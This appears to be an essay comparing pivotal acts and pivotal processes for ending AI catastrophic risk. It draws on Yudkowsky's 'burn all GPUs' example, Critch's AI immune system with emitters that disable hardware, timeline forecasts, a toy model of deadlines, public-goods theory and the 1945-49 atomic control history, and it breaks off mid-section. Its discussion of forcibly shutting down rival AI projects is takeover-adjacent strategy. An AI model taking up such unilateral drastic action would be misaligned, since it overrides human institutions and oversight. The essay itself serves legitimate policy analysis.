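# Whether institutional slowness cripples pivotal processes as much as pivotal acts

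## Pivotal acts, pivotal processes and the time available

People who expect artificial intelligence to become catastrophically dangerous disagree about how the world could get through the danger. Some think somebody will have to carry out a pivotal act, a single decisive step that stops every dangerous AI project. Others think many governments and companies could bring about the same change through a pivotal process, in which each does a part. But governments and companies often take years to agree on anything, and if the danger arrives sooner, a pivotal process may fail just as a pivotal act fails when someone takes it too late. Defenders of pivotal processes answer that delay does less damage to a shared effort, because it gives some protection before it is finished. A laboratory or government that thinks institutions are hopelessly late has a reason to prepare drastic measures alone,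 while one that thinks partial progress counts has a reason to start negotiating now.

A *pivotal act* is one large action by a single actor that moves the world off a dangerous path, such as disabling all rival AI projects. A *pivotal process* is a change of the same size that many institutions bring about, each doing part of it. Both aim to end the *acute risk period*, the time when someone could build an AI that causes a global catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. *Institutional slowness* is the calendar time organisations need to decide, negotiate, legislate, ratify and enforce. The *deadline* is the unknown date after which a measure is too late to prevent the harm it targets. In a *cumulative process*, each completed step gives some protection by itself, while a *threshold process* gives little or none until its last essential step or member is in place.

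"Pivotal act" originally had a narrower meaning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, wrote it up in 2015 on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The entry compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, the red ones good and the black ones fatal. A card that slows the dealing by one per cent is not pivotal, and neither is one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent, though it would be welcome. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent is pivotal. By that standard, a measure that only delays dangerous AI for a few years does not qualify unless somebody can use those years to change the odds. The entry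 treats a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

Few people seem to have read this. The LessWrong post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* says that its author first heard people discuss the term in 2020 and saw it spread after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021. It suggests that most readers had picked up the term from context.

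### Yudkowsky's case for a single act

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that the ability to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full breadth of human ability, would spread quickly. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He estimates that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to, followed by weaker and weaker ones. If the powerful developers all hold back together, they only delay this, unless hardware and software progress both stop worldwide. A careful project that builds only a weak, harmless system doesn't help either, because a less careful one will build a stronger system some months later. He concludes that while only one or a few developers have AGI, they must use it to do something large enough to stop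 everyone else from building an unaligned AGI, one whose goals its makers have failed to make safe.

His usual example is "burn all GPUs", in which an AGI designs tiny machines that find and destroy the world's AI chips. He chose it as a slight overestimate of the power the task requires and as a test for other people's plans, not as a proposal. He thought that if a method for making AI safe could not produce a safe system strong enough to burn all GPUs, it probably could not produce one strong enough to prevent the next project from ending the world.

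The example also explains why he was so pessimistic about pivotal acts. He held that no weak pivotal act exists, because any AI powerful enough to stop all other AGI projects would be dangerous if its builders had made a mistake, and they would have to get it right on the first serious attempt.

The times he gave for this are short. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), the transcript of a chat with mostly anonymous guests, he expected somebody else to build AGI "3 months or 2 years later". In his sketch, DeepMind comes first, another laboratory follows within about a year, and after two years the technology starts to reach Facebook's researchers, hobbyists and intelligence agencies stealing code from one another. Even in plausible best cases, he did not know how to hold back the next competitor for more than a couple of years. These are his own judgements, and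 neither text derives them from data.

A guest asked Yudkowsky whether the problem was mainly technical or mainly social. He replied that it was technical, because a handful of cooperating projects could not prevent the next AGI, and neither could a handful of major governments unwilling to start nuclear wars over it. The guest objected that this sounded like a very large coordination problem. Yudkowsky answered that he had not seriously considered a world coordinated enough to shut down its computing industry, because Earth was never going to go that way. The argument for a pivotal act therefore assumes that institutions will fail, and someone who thought institutions could act in time would have much less reason to accept its conclusion.

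Elsewhere in the chat, Yudkowsky was asked about stirring up public fear of AI research. He wondered what three months or two years of delay would be for if everyone died at the end. A guest pointed out that public opposition had probably slowed the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky did not dispute the delay, but replied that the public's reaction had been crude, had ruled out good uses along with bad ones and had driven the science into other countries. The example is weak evidence that a loose process, such as diffuse public pressure, can hold a technology back for a long time, though human genetics offered nobody the profits that AI does.

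In a preface to the transcript, Yudkowsky passed on a reminder from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher in Berkeley, that this kind of pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because people who think coordination is impossible do not try it. Since 2023, Yudkowsky has publicly argued for a worldwide halt by international agreement, which is a pivotal process in the terms used here.

### Critch's alternative

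Critch set out his own view in two posts the following year. The April post, Critch (2022), *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, describes the harm that planning a pivotal act does even if the act never happens. A laboratory that means to shut down its competitors by force has to hire people who tolerate a hostile stance toward the rest of the world. Other institutions will not want to work with it, and its staff will start to distrust one another as the team grows. If it ever obtains the technology, it will feel pressure to strike before anyone can stop it. Competitors who learn of the plan, perhaps from departing employees, will fear for their property and even their safety, and will race harder and take more risks.

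Critch agreed with two of the premises behind the plan, that AGI could cause human extinction and that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe AGI, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. He denied that the owner of the first AGI must therefore attack the others. He argued that well before AGI, a company will probably develop abilities that surprise people. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who did not believe them possible or did not find them worrying, and those outsiders can then begin to help with regulation. He even favoured devices that disable computer hardware in an emergency, but he opposed AGI companies planning to build them.

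An act of Yudkowsky's kind cannot begin until somebody has AGI, so it has to fit into the gap between the first AGI and the next. Critch's process can start years earlier, which gives slow institutions more time, provided that the early demonstrations persuade anyone. Several readers doubted that they would. One commenter asked what good it does a worried person to say that a task belongs to the United Nations if that person has no way to make the United Nations care, and called this the biggest point in dispute. Another was more hopeful, arguing that a shock does not make political actors wiser but can change their priorities. In this commenter's example, someone who had already met the regulators, built the vaccine factories and designed the emergency trials would have won approval much faster when COVID-19 came.

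*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022), the second post, appeared in June and introduced the term "pivotal process". Its example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse emitters is ready to disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process with the same outcome if several states and companies separately did parts of it, with some designing the emitters and others installing them in various countries.

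Critch thought a pivotal process would be safer because it "can happen in a piecemeal fashion" and does not change the whole world at once. He also thought it would be easier, because nobody would alarm others by preparing to remake the world alone, and no laboratory would have to recruit staff willing to do so. He conceded that coordination among many actors takes more effort and is very difficult, and he did not predict success. Neither post contains an estimate of how long a pivotal process would take.

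A process can also be piecemeal and yet protect no one until every piece is in place. The two halves of the immune system seem quite different in this respect. Better security plausibly accumulates, because each device that becomes harder to break into is one fewer for a rogue AI to take over. The emitters are closer to a threshold process, because a rogue AI can run in any country that has none. A commenter raised a version of this problem when he asked what the system would do if it were in the United States and the suspected AI were in China or Russia.

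Yudkowsky pressed the same point in his reply, asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use on a country that refused to submit. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and he suspected that Critch's version sounded milder only because it was vaguer. This is a strong reply to that example, but it leaves open whether other processes could do without coercion, or could protect people even if some countries do not take part.

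### The replies about time and about smoothness

Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, made the objection about time most directly in the comments under the June post. He expected that once some group worked out how to build AGI, an AGI would destroy the world within a few years unless a pivotal act or a pivotal process had finished first, so both face the same deadline. He also expected careful projects to be much slower than careless ones to begin with. Any unnecessary step that slows a careful project further then either makes it finish too late or leads its leaders to cut corners on safety because they see time running out.

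Bensinger noted that people may call a plan safer because it is less likely to *cause* a bad outcome or because it is less likely to be *followed* by one. When the US Food and Drug Administration blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the harm that bad tests might do, but the lack of tests did far more harm. Similarly, red tape can make an AGI project less likely to cause a bad outcome by making the project irrelevant. He added that more complicated plans can fail in more places.

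Bensinger himself limited the scope of this argument. He strongly favoured sane, non-adversarial ways to slow the whole field, but he worried about slowing a particular project while it is building, aligning and deploying its AGI. A rule that slows every developer also pushes the deadline back, whereas one that only conscientious developers obey takes time only from them. Whether institutional delay cripples a process therefore depends partly on whom the institutions slow down in the meantime. Bensinger also welcomed the idea of pivotal processes and said that people should choose one if it turned out to be the most likely to work. He objected mainly to making pivotal acts a forbidden topic.

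Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on AI alignment in Prague, thought the disagreement was about more than timetables. In his view, the idea of a pivotal act draws attention to a narrow set of dramatic events and excludes plans made of many small shifts, such as one that each year gets a fifth of AI developers to take safety seriously. Such plans will seem natural to people who expect many small efforts to change the world's course gradually, but useless to those who expect abrupt changes. The disagreement also depends on how likely people think disaster is by default, since someone who thinks it nearly certain has more reason to gamble on an act with unpredictable results. Kulveit guessed that acts planned as pivotal acts had perhaps a 2 to 5 per cent chance of being the solution.

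The same debate includes an analogy to nuclear power stations. Engineers make them safe mainly with layers of defence that keep a failure from spreading, although if a team had burst into the control room at Chernobyl and shut down the reactor properly, it would have prevented the disaster. Kulveit's side thinks most AI safety will also come from layers of defence.

Bensinger argued that some things change gradually and others do not, so each case has to be examined directly. He did not accept that the two sides simply had different instincts about how gradual change tends to be. Human brains have no special machinery for physics or chemistry, yet once people could do science they could do every kind, so he expected a general AI to gain many abilities at once. He also compared a pivotal act to a particular key for a particular lock, and rejected the description of it as a desperate gamble.

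The two sides make different predictions about the period between harmless AI and lethal AI. If there is a long period in which systems are impressive and somewhat dangerous but still controllable, institutions can react to what they see, and even half-finished defences can be useful. If that period is short or absent, most of what a pivotal process has achieved by the time lethal AI arrives may be irrelevant.

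Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, expected a long stretch of time. In his June 2022 essay "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", he shared much of Yudkowsky's alarm but rejected the idea of a pivotal act. He argued that aligned AI systems can shorten the period of risk by advancing alignment research and by demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned systems are. They can also take the opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise use to grow explosively, for example by doing the profitable work or closing the security holes first. Together, these contributions can greatly reduce the risk even if none is decisive. He thought that searching for a single act leads to unrealistic stories about the future and bad ideas about what AI laboratories should do.

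Christiano's argument adds what Critch's process lacked, contributions that would each plausibly help on its own. His approach also depends less on legislatures, because developers and their AI systems would do much of the work at their own speed. Its weak point is the assumption that AI becomes very useful for safety research *before* it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Yudkowsky thinks the danger comes first, or that the interval is too short to use.

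### How much time there is

When the debate began, even the pessimists' published forecasts spanned decades. The preface to the 2021 transcript includes an estimate by Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, that AGI had about an 85 per cent chance of arriving by 2070 but could also come in two years. By 2026 some published dates were much nearer, though they referred to different events. None of these dates is an estimate of the deadline, which depends on when an AI could first cause a global catastrophe and how soon others could follow.

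The nearest date is OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes this as a system that can advance AI and alignment research under human supervision. Automating research may bring dangerous AI closer but is not the same as having it. The Information reported that the company set the target in the autumn of 2025, together with an earlier one, a "research intern" by September 2026. By its own measurements, OpenAI met the earlier target on time with a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That makes the 2028 target harder to dismiss as publicity. But OpenAI's agents were still well short of it in the summer of 2026. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and high-level planning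 made up a very small part of what the agents produced.

In a February 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, Thomas Kwa puts a stronger version of the milestone somewhat later. In his simple eight-parameter model, AI automates 99 per cent of AI research and development in about 2032. He made that estimate before the year's most striking data came out.

Those data concern *pretraining*, the first stage in making a language model, in which it learns to predict text. To measure the result, researchers give the model *N* pieces of text that it has not seen and note the probability *p* that it assigned to each piece that actually came next. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of the negative logarithms:

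loss = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

In the last term, *n* stands for the final piece, number *N*. Better predictions give a lower loss. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, as a basis for shared safety limits. Two months earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned that the leading companies must pace themselves.

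*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR's analysis of these figures, fitted two straight lines to the published models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. These rates can't be turned into a date for dangerous AI, because nobody knows at what loss a model becomes dangerous. In a comment reproduced in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

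The new rate may not last, either. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model of about March 2026 as the results of two years of research arriving together. On this account the steep line shows a company catching up, and it should flatten once the backlog is gone. The curve also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models improve at tasks by trial and reward. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. So progress can be fast even while the loss stays flat, as it nearly did at OpenAI between 2023 and late 2025.

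Other evidence besides this curve also supports a general acceleration. The research group Epoch AI had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, by comparing how well different trend lines predicted data they had not been fitted to. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Pachocki thinks that a burst of new training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. None of this shows that Bensinger is right and Kulveit wrong, because the acceleration METR found gives institutions less time but is not the sudden leap to lethal ability that the case for a pivotal act assumes.

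Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea of a single date. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they compare AI to electricity, which factories took decades to exploit because they had to reorganise their buildings and work around it. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and the slow process by which people and organisations adopt those products. They expect the effects on the economy and society to unfold over decades. They recommend building resilience, meaning many overlapping defences that limit damage and help recovery, and oppose drastic measures based on speculative risks. If they are right, institutional slowness matters much less, because the habits and procedures that delay regulation also delay the use of dangerous systems.

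Institutional slowness seems to hold AI back least inside the companies that build it. Before June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours than its staff worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its staff. An economy that was slow to adopt AI would not necessarily give regulators more time if the danger came from a laboratory that had already reorganised itself around the technology.

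## What a delay costs an act and a process

Nobody knows the deadline, so nobody can say in advance that a plan will be late. A delay does harm only if the deadline falls during it. Once the deadline has passed, a late act achieves nothing, while a process loses only the steps it has not yet completed, as is usually claimed. But people have to choose between the two before the deadline, when it is less clear that the process has any advantage.

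### A model of lateness

A small model makes the comparison easier. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are arbitrary. Let S(*t*) be the chance that the deadline falls after time *t*. An act that adds *B* points of protection and is ready at time *d* is worth, on average,

*B* × S(*d*)

A process has several steps. If step *i* adds *b*ᵢ points at time *d*ᵢ, and there are *k* steps, the process is worth

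*b*₁ × S(*d*₁) + *b*₂ × S(*d*₂) + … + *b*ₖ × S(*d*ₖ)

One point can stand for one percentage point more chance that humanity survives.

Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten years. An act worth 80 points is ready in year 4, when there is a 60 per cent chance that the deadline is still ahead, so its expected value is 80 × 0.6 = 48. A process has four steps worth 20 points each, in years 1, 3, 5 and 7. Its expected value is 20 × (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.3), also 48. If the act and every step of the process slip by a year, both expected values fall to 40.

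Dividing the work into steps does not by itself reduce the loss from a delay. Each delayed measure loses, on average, its points multiplied by the chance that the deadline falls between the old date and the new one. Under this deadline that chance is 10 per cent for any year, so delaying all 80 points by a year loses 8, whether they arrive together as an act or in four parts as a process.

The act and the process differ in their spread of outcomes. The act has a 40 per cent chance of delivering nothing on schedule and a 50 per cent chance after the delay, compared with 10 and 20 per cent for the process. But on schedule the act also has a 60 per cent chance of delivering all 80 points, and the process only 30 per cent. If the points are percentage points of survival, someone who cares only about survival should be indifferent, because the chance of survival is 48 per cent either way. The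 process's lower risk of delivering nothing is an advantage only if the first points of protection do more good than the last. If anything short of the full 80 is useless, as Yudkowsky's argument suggests, the act is twice as good.

The result changes if the danger falls within a narrower period. The table also includes a deadline equally likely to fall at any time between years 2 and 5, and a threshold process that delivers all its 80 points in year 7.

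| Plan | Deadline in years 0–10: on time | One year late | Deadline in years 2–5: on time | One year late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act, ready in year 4 | 48 | 40 | 26.7 | 0 |
| Cumulative process, years 1, 3, 5 and 7 | 48 | 40 | 33.3 | 26.7 |
| Threshold process, complete in year 7 | 24 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

With the narrower deadline, a year's delay makes the act worthless, while the cumulative process loses only a fifth of its value. The process does well mainly because its first step, even a year late, is in place before the danger begins. A less impressive reason is that its last two steps come too late even on the original schedule, so they have no value to lose.

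Long delays also favour the cumulative process. With the ten-year deadline, the act and the process lose value at the same rate for the first three years of delay. After a six-year delay, the act is worth nothing, while the process is still worth 8 points. Slow institutions may also stretch a timetable instead of shifting it. If everything takes twice as long as planned, the act is worth 16 points and the process 24, because the first step slips by only one year.

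All this assumes the steps are equally valuable. Institutions often begin with what is easy to agree on, which may protect very little. If the four steps are worth 5, 10, 25 and 40 points in that order, the process is worth 36 points, well below the act, but in the reverse order it is worth 60. A process that starts with declarations and leaves enforcement to the end has most of the weaknesses of a late act.

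An earlier model also favours early work, though only in one of its two versions. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compared AI safety work aimed at scenarios in which AI arrives within 20 years with work aimed at scenarios in which it arrives in 20 to 70 years. The later scenarios seemed much more likely, but if AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, so each additional contribution counts for more. With median guesses from a handful of researchers, the first version made extra work on the early scenarios about three times as valuable as extra work on the later ones. The second version assumed that early work attracts more work later, and it made work on the later scenarios about 50% more valuable. Cotton-Barratt treated both versions as crude, but they still suggest that early protective measures have advantages beyond coming sooner,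 unless they use up effort that would have built something larger.

### Deadlines that are not fixed dates

Real forecasts rise to an early peak and then have a long tail, unlike either of the two deadlines in the table. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario "AI 2027". Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030. He put the chance of transformative AI arriving during the current US presidential term at 28 per cent, during the next at 35 per cent, during the one after at 13 per cent, and later at 24 per cent.

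If these dates were the deadline, an act worth 80 points would be worth about 58 if ready at the end of the current term, 30 four years later and 19 four years after that. The first four-year delay removes more than twice as much value as the second. Delay therefore does the most harm to measures that would otherwise be ready just before the peak, while a treaty already expected in the 2030s loses less by slipping further. Ord's own forecast is broader, with a median of 2038 and a one in five chance within five years. It concerns AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, which is closer to what "deadline" means here. Both forecasts date from early 2026, before the acceleration that METR measured in November.

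An act of Yudkowsky's kind has no fixed date either, because it has to fit into the gap between the first AGI and the next. If that gap is equally likely to be any length in his range of three months to two years, an act that takes six months has an 86 per cent chance of being in time, and a year's delay after the first AGI cuts that to 29 per cent. Whether the first AGI arrives in 2028 or 2038 does not change these odds, because the gap moves with it. But the arrival date matters enormously for a process that starts now, because institutions would do most of their work in those ten years.

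A process can also change the deadline. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety, which includes alignment research and the preparedness of institutions, improves at a fixed speed. The *frontier* is the capability of the more advanced firm. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the level that safety has reached. Above it, disaster can strike at any moment, and the rate of risk λ depends on the distance *D* between the two. The chance of having avoided disaster up to time *t* is

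S(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(*D*ₛ) d*s*)

In words, the risk accumulates over time, and it accumulates faster the further capability has run ahead of safety.

In this model, systems that are already too capable remain dangerous after a pause until safety catches up, and a later pause leaves a larger gap to close. Suppose that safety improves half as fast as racing firms do, and that each year's worth of full-speed progress beyond the safe level adds 10 per cent a year to the rate of risk. If the firms start level with safety, race for two years and then stop, safety takes another two years to catch up, and the chance of getting through is 82 per cent. If they stop after three years, the chance is 64 per cent. The numbers are again arbitrary, but because the rate of risk grows in proportion to the gap, the accumulated risk grows with the square of the time spent racing.

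Partial measures also help. If both firms slow to three quarters of full speed, capability's lead over safety grows only half as fast, and every later measure has a better chance of arriving in time. The simple table omits this effect, which is probably the best argument for a slow process that begins early.

### When steps add up

A threshold process has none of these advantages. With the ten-year deadline, it is worth 24 points, half as much as the cumulative process with the same final date, and a one-year delay cuts its value by a third. Being piecemeal, as Critch wanted in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, is therefore not enough to protect a process from delay.

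Economists call something a *public good* if it benefits everyone, including those who did not help provide it. They had traditionally assumed that contributions add up, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. For a *weakest-link* good, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contribution provides. In his example, each citizen of a low-lying island builds a dike on their own land, and the island floods if the weakest dike breaks. For a *best-shot* good, only the largest contribution counts, so one success is enough.

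The economist Scott Barrett applied these ideas to relations between countries in his 2007 book "Why Cooperate?". He calls additive goods *aggregate-effort* goods. Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, explains that protecting the climate does not need Monaco or Montenegro, because their emissions hardly matter, whereas eradicating polio needs every country. Protecting the ozone layer is another aggregate-effort good, and the treaty for it, the Montreal Protocol, is an example of a cumulative process. A pivotal act is a best-shot good, like deflecting an asteroid, which one country could do for everybody.

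Delays do much more harm when every member's part is essential than when the parts add up. Suppose each member of a coalition independently has a 90 per cent chance of doing its part before the deadline. If the parts add up, the coalition can expect 90 per cent of the protection, however many members it has. If every part is essential, the chance of any protection is 59 per cent with five members, 35 per cent with ten and 12 per cent with twenty. Shared causes of delay would make these figures less extreme, but each additional essential member could still make the whole effort late.

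A single campaign can be both an act and a process. *Challenges to global measles eradication* distinguishes elimination, which clears a disease from one area, from eradication, which removes it from the world. A country that eliminated smallpox protected its people even if its neighbours failed, but it had to keep vaccinating until the last country succeeded, in case the disease returned from abroad. The World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization, adopted its first resolution on eradicating smallpox in 1959, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. Most of the health benefit accumulated during those 18 years, but countries could stop vaccinating only at the end. The campaign against polio began in 1988, but three countries still had the disease when the essay appeared.

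The last endemic case of smallpox was in Somalia, whose government fell in 1991. According to the Resources commentary *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, the disease might still exist if the authorities had not isolated the patient and vaccinated his contacts, and the world probably could not repeat the success today. A delay can therefore do more than postpone a threshold process, because a necessary partner may become unable to do its part in the meantime.

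### Which kind AI safety is

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that AI safety could accumulate, with national and regional rules serving as building blocks for international standards. They point out that nuclear, aviation and food safety developed nationally or regionally before international standards followed. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, for example, led first to improvements in the United States.

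The comparison works best for local harms. A country that inspects its own reactors or food protects its own people, but one that forbids dangerous AI at home gains little if another country builds it. Blomquist and colleagues accept that advanced AI may pose rapid, borderless risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome, which makes restraint a weakest-link good.

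Fudenberg and Koh's model has the same feature. Only the more advanced firm's capability affects the risk, so if one of two equally advanced firms slows down while the other races, the risk rises as fast as before. The number of essential members may be small, though. A halt to frontier AI needs every country that could build it, but no others.

Other parts of AI safety tolerate delay better. Like computer security improvements, evaluation methods accumulate, because a method that one laboratory publishes is available to all the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that international coordination does not require identical rules everywhere, but does require attention to the gaps that cross-border development leaves, and it treats coordination as a continuing part of safety rather than a last step. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, also distinguished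 between parts of the problem. Solving the technical problem of making AI safe could be a single best effort, while refraining from seizing the benefits of superintelligence for one country requires mutual restraint. How well a pivotal process tolerates delay therefore depends on what it involves. Security improvements and evaluation methods tolerate it fairly well, but a worldwide ban does not.

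Hirshleifer argued that people are less tempted to free ride on weakest-link goods, where every contribution is essential, because nobody else can make up for what they withhold. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly supported this, finding the least free riding on weakest-link goods and the most on best-shot goods. By that reasoning, the few countries essential to a ban on dangerous AI should be more willing to take part than countries that share the cost of reducing emissions.

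But those willing to contribute may still act slowly, and their willingness depends on trust that others will contribute too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms always race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. In between, both racing and mutual restraint are stable, so two firms that would each prefer restraint may still race. Smallpox eradication very nearly failed, and money for it was hard to raise even though the benefits exceeded the costs by more than 400 to one.

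Threshold processes may create some of their own delay. Researchers study this with the *collective-risk dilemma*, a game in which a group has several rounds to collect a target sum and risks losing everything if it falls short. In the simulations in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, players tended to pay their fair share, but as late as they could. Groups also failed more often when they did not know the target. However, Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2013) found in *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* that at intermediate risk, groups do better if they can contribute over several rounds, because players can respond to one another. These players knew when the game would end, whereas governments that put off their share without knowing the deadline may well miss it.

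### Steps that wait for one another, and steps that disappear

Delay also does more harm to a process if its steps have to happen in order. In the example with the ten-year deadline, suppose each step can begin only after the previous one. A one-year delay in the first step then pushes back all four and loses 8 points, while the same delay in the last step loses 2. If the steps run in parallel, a one-year delay in any one of them loses 2 points because it doesn't delay the others.

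Governments do much of their work in series. A legislature passes a law, an agency writes the detailed rules, companies get time to comply, and only then can anyone enforce it. Until then, the law may protect nobody. Countries that legislate separately work in parallel, unless each waits to see what the others do. In a 2014 essay on the timing of work to reduce existential risk, Ord listed "serial depth" among the reasons to begin some work early. More money and staff can speed up parallel tasks much more than tasks that have to follow one another.

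The formula also assumes that a completed step stays in place. But laws and orders can be repealed, and a repealed step helps only if the deadline falls while it is in force. If the first 20-point step begins in year 1 and a new government abolishes it in year 3, its value drops from 18 points to 4. That 14-point loss is larger than the loss from delaying all four steps by a year.

Such reversals have already happened in AI policy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how a 2023 US order required companies building powerful AI models to share safety details with the government, and how that oversight disappeared after the change of administration. Early steps are worth most in the model, but in practice they are often executive orders or voluntary promises, which are quick to make and easy to undo. A slower law may be worth more if it survives two elections. Acts can also be reversed,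 since people can rebuild destroyed chips.

### What remains to do after an act

So far, the act has received all 80 points in the model on the day it succeeds, which is generous. Cederborg argues in the LessWrong post *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* that even after an act removes every competitor, the people who carried it out may still have to hurry. In his scenario, people with artificially enhanced intelligence build a limited AI that copies their minds into a computer and gives them unlimited time to design a second, far more powerful AI. A majority can vote to launch the second AI or to take away some members' votes.

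Then the newest and most capable members discover that the latest enhancement has changed their values. If the other members find out, they may disenfranchise the newest ones, whose best chance to influence the future is to persuade everyone to launch soon, with a goal for the AI that nobody has examined properly. Cederborg calls this *internal time pressure*. He thinks it is dangerous because a flawed goal can look acceptable for a long time. One prominent proposal for combining everybody's wishes into a goal for an AI gave extra influence to people who value hurting others, and nobody noticed for many years.

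The scenario is elaborate, and Cederborg concedes that every detail makes it less likely. He offers it to refute the belief that there will certainly be time for careful thought later, and one plausible case is enough for that. It is weak evidence of how often such pressure would arise. His shorter example is more persuasive because it assumes only ordinary politics. Suppose the public controls the limited AI, and a two-thirds majority in a referendum can launch the powerful one. A group whose two-thirds majority is shrinking each year has a reason to vote now rather than study the proposal for another decade.

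Arbital's examples of pivotal acts include an AI that copies the minds of fifty researchers and runs them 10,000 times faster, even though the researchers might still fail at the remaining work. This counts against one reader's objection that an act must buy ample time to be pivotal.

Part of that work is institutional. Somebody has to decide who controls the remaining AI, who may change its goals, and how a losing side can be sure of being heard later. These are questions for constitutions and treaties, and a group that has just shut down its rivals by force would have to settle them with people who have little reason to trust it. If the chance of settling them in the time the act provides is 70 per cent, the 48 points fall to 33.6, and slower institutions reduce that chance.

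## International control and preventive force during the US atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. To keep the Soviet Union from getting them, it could try to put atomic energy everywhere under international control, which required the agreement of many governments. It could also use or threaten force while no other country could retaliate with atomic bombs. Both the process of negotiating control and the act of force had to come before the Soviet Union had a bomb, which it first tested on 29 August 1949.

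### The plan for international control

Governments moved quickly at first. The United States, Britain and Canada called for international control in November 1945, the Soviet Union joined them in December, and in January 1946 the new United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to make proposals (Wu 1972, *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress).

The American plan came from five consultants to a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department. David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency, chaired the consultants, who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium, the plants that could turn it into explosives, and the stockpiles. If a country seized a plant on its own territory, the seizure would alert all the others.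 According to Wu, the consultants thought such a country would then need about a year to build enough bombs to pose a serious threat. They did not claim that the plan would give more warning than that.

The consultants acknowledged that international control would take effect slowly. Governments would first have to negotiate and ratify a charter. The authority would then take over one activity after another, beginning with raw materials, and would be more or less fully at work after "a period of years". The consultants expected the American monopoly to fade within five to twenty years in any case. They also admitted that the information Washington would have to share at the start might speed up a rival's work, conceivably by "a year or so", so the first step of the process could have shortened the monopoly.

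President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch's speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the international authority but added punishment for violators. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could veto such punishment, and Baruch wanted them to give up the veto in atomic matters because, he told the commission, "to delay may be to die." He thought a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

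Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed sanctions, apparently because they considered them unworkable. The Soviet Union, which other countries could easily outvote, treated the veto as a basic condition of its membership in the United Nations. Baruch's remedy for slow enforcement thus became one of the main obstacles to an agreement.

Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet counterproposal five days after Baruch spoke. He wanted a treaty that banned the production and use of atomic weapons and required their destruction within three months. A system of control would follow. In July he rejected the American proposals as a whole and in their separate parts.

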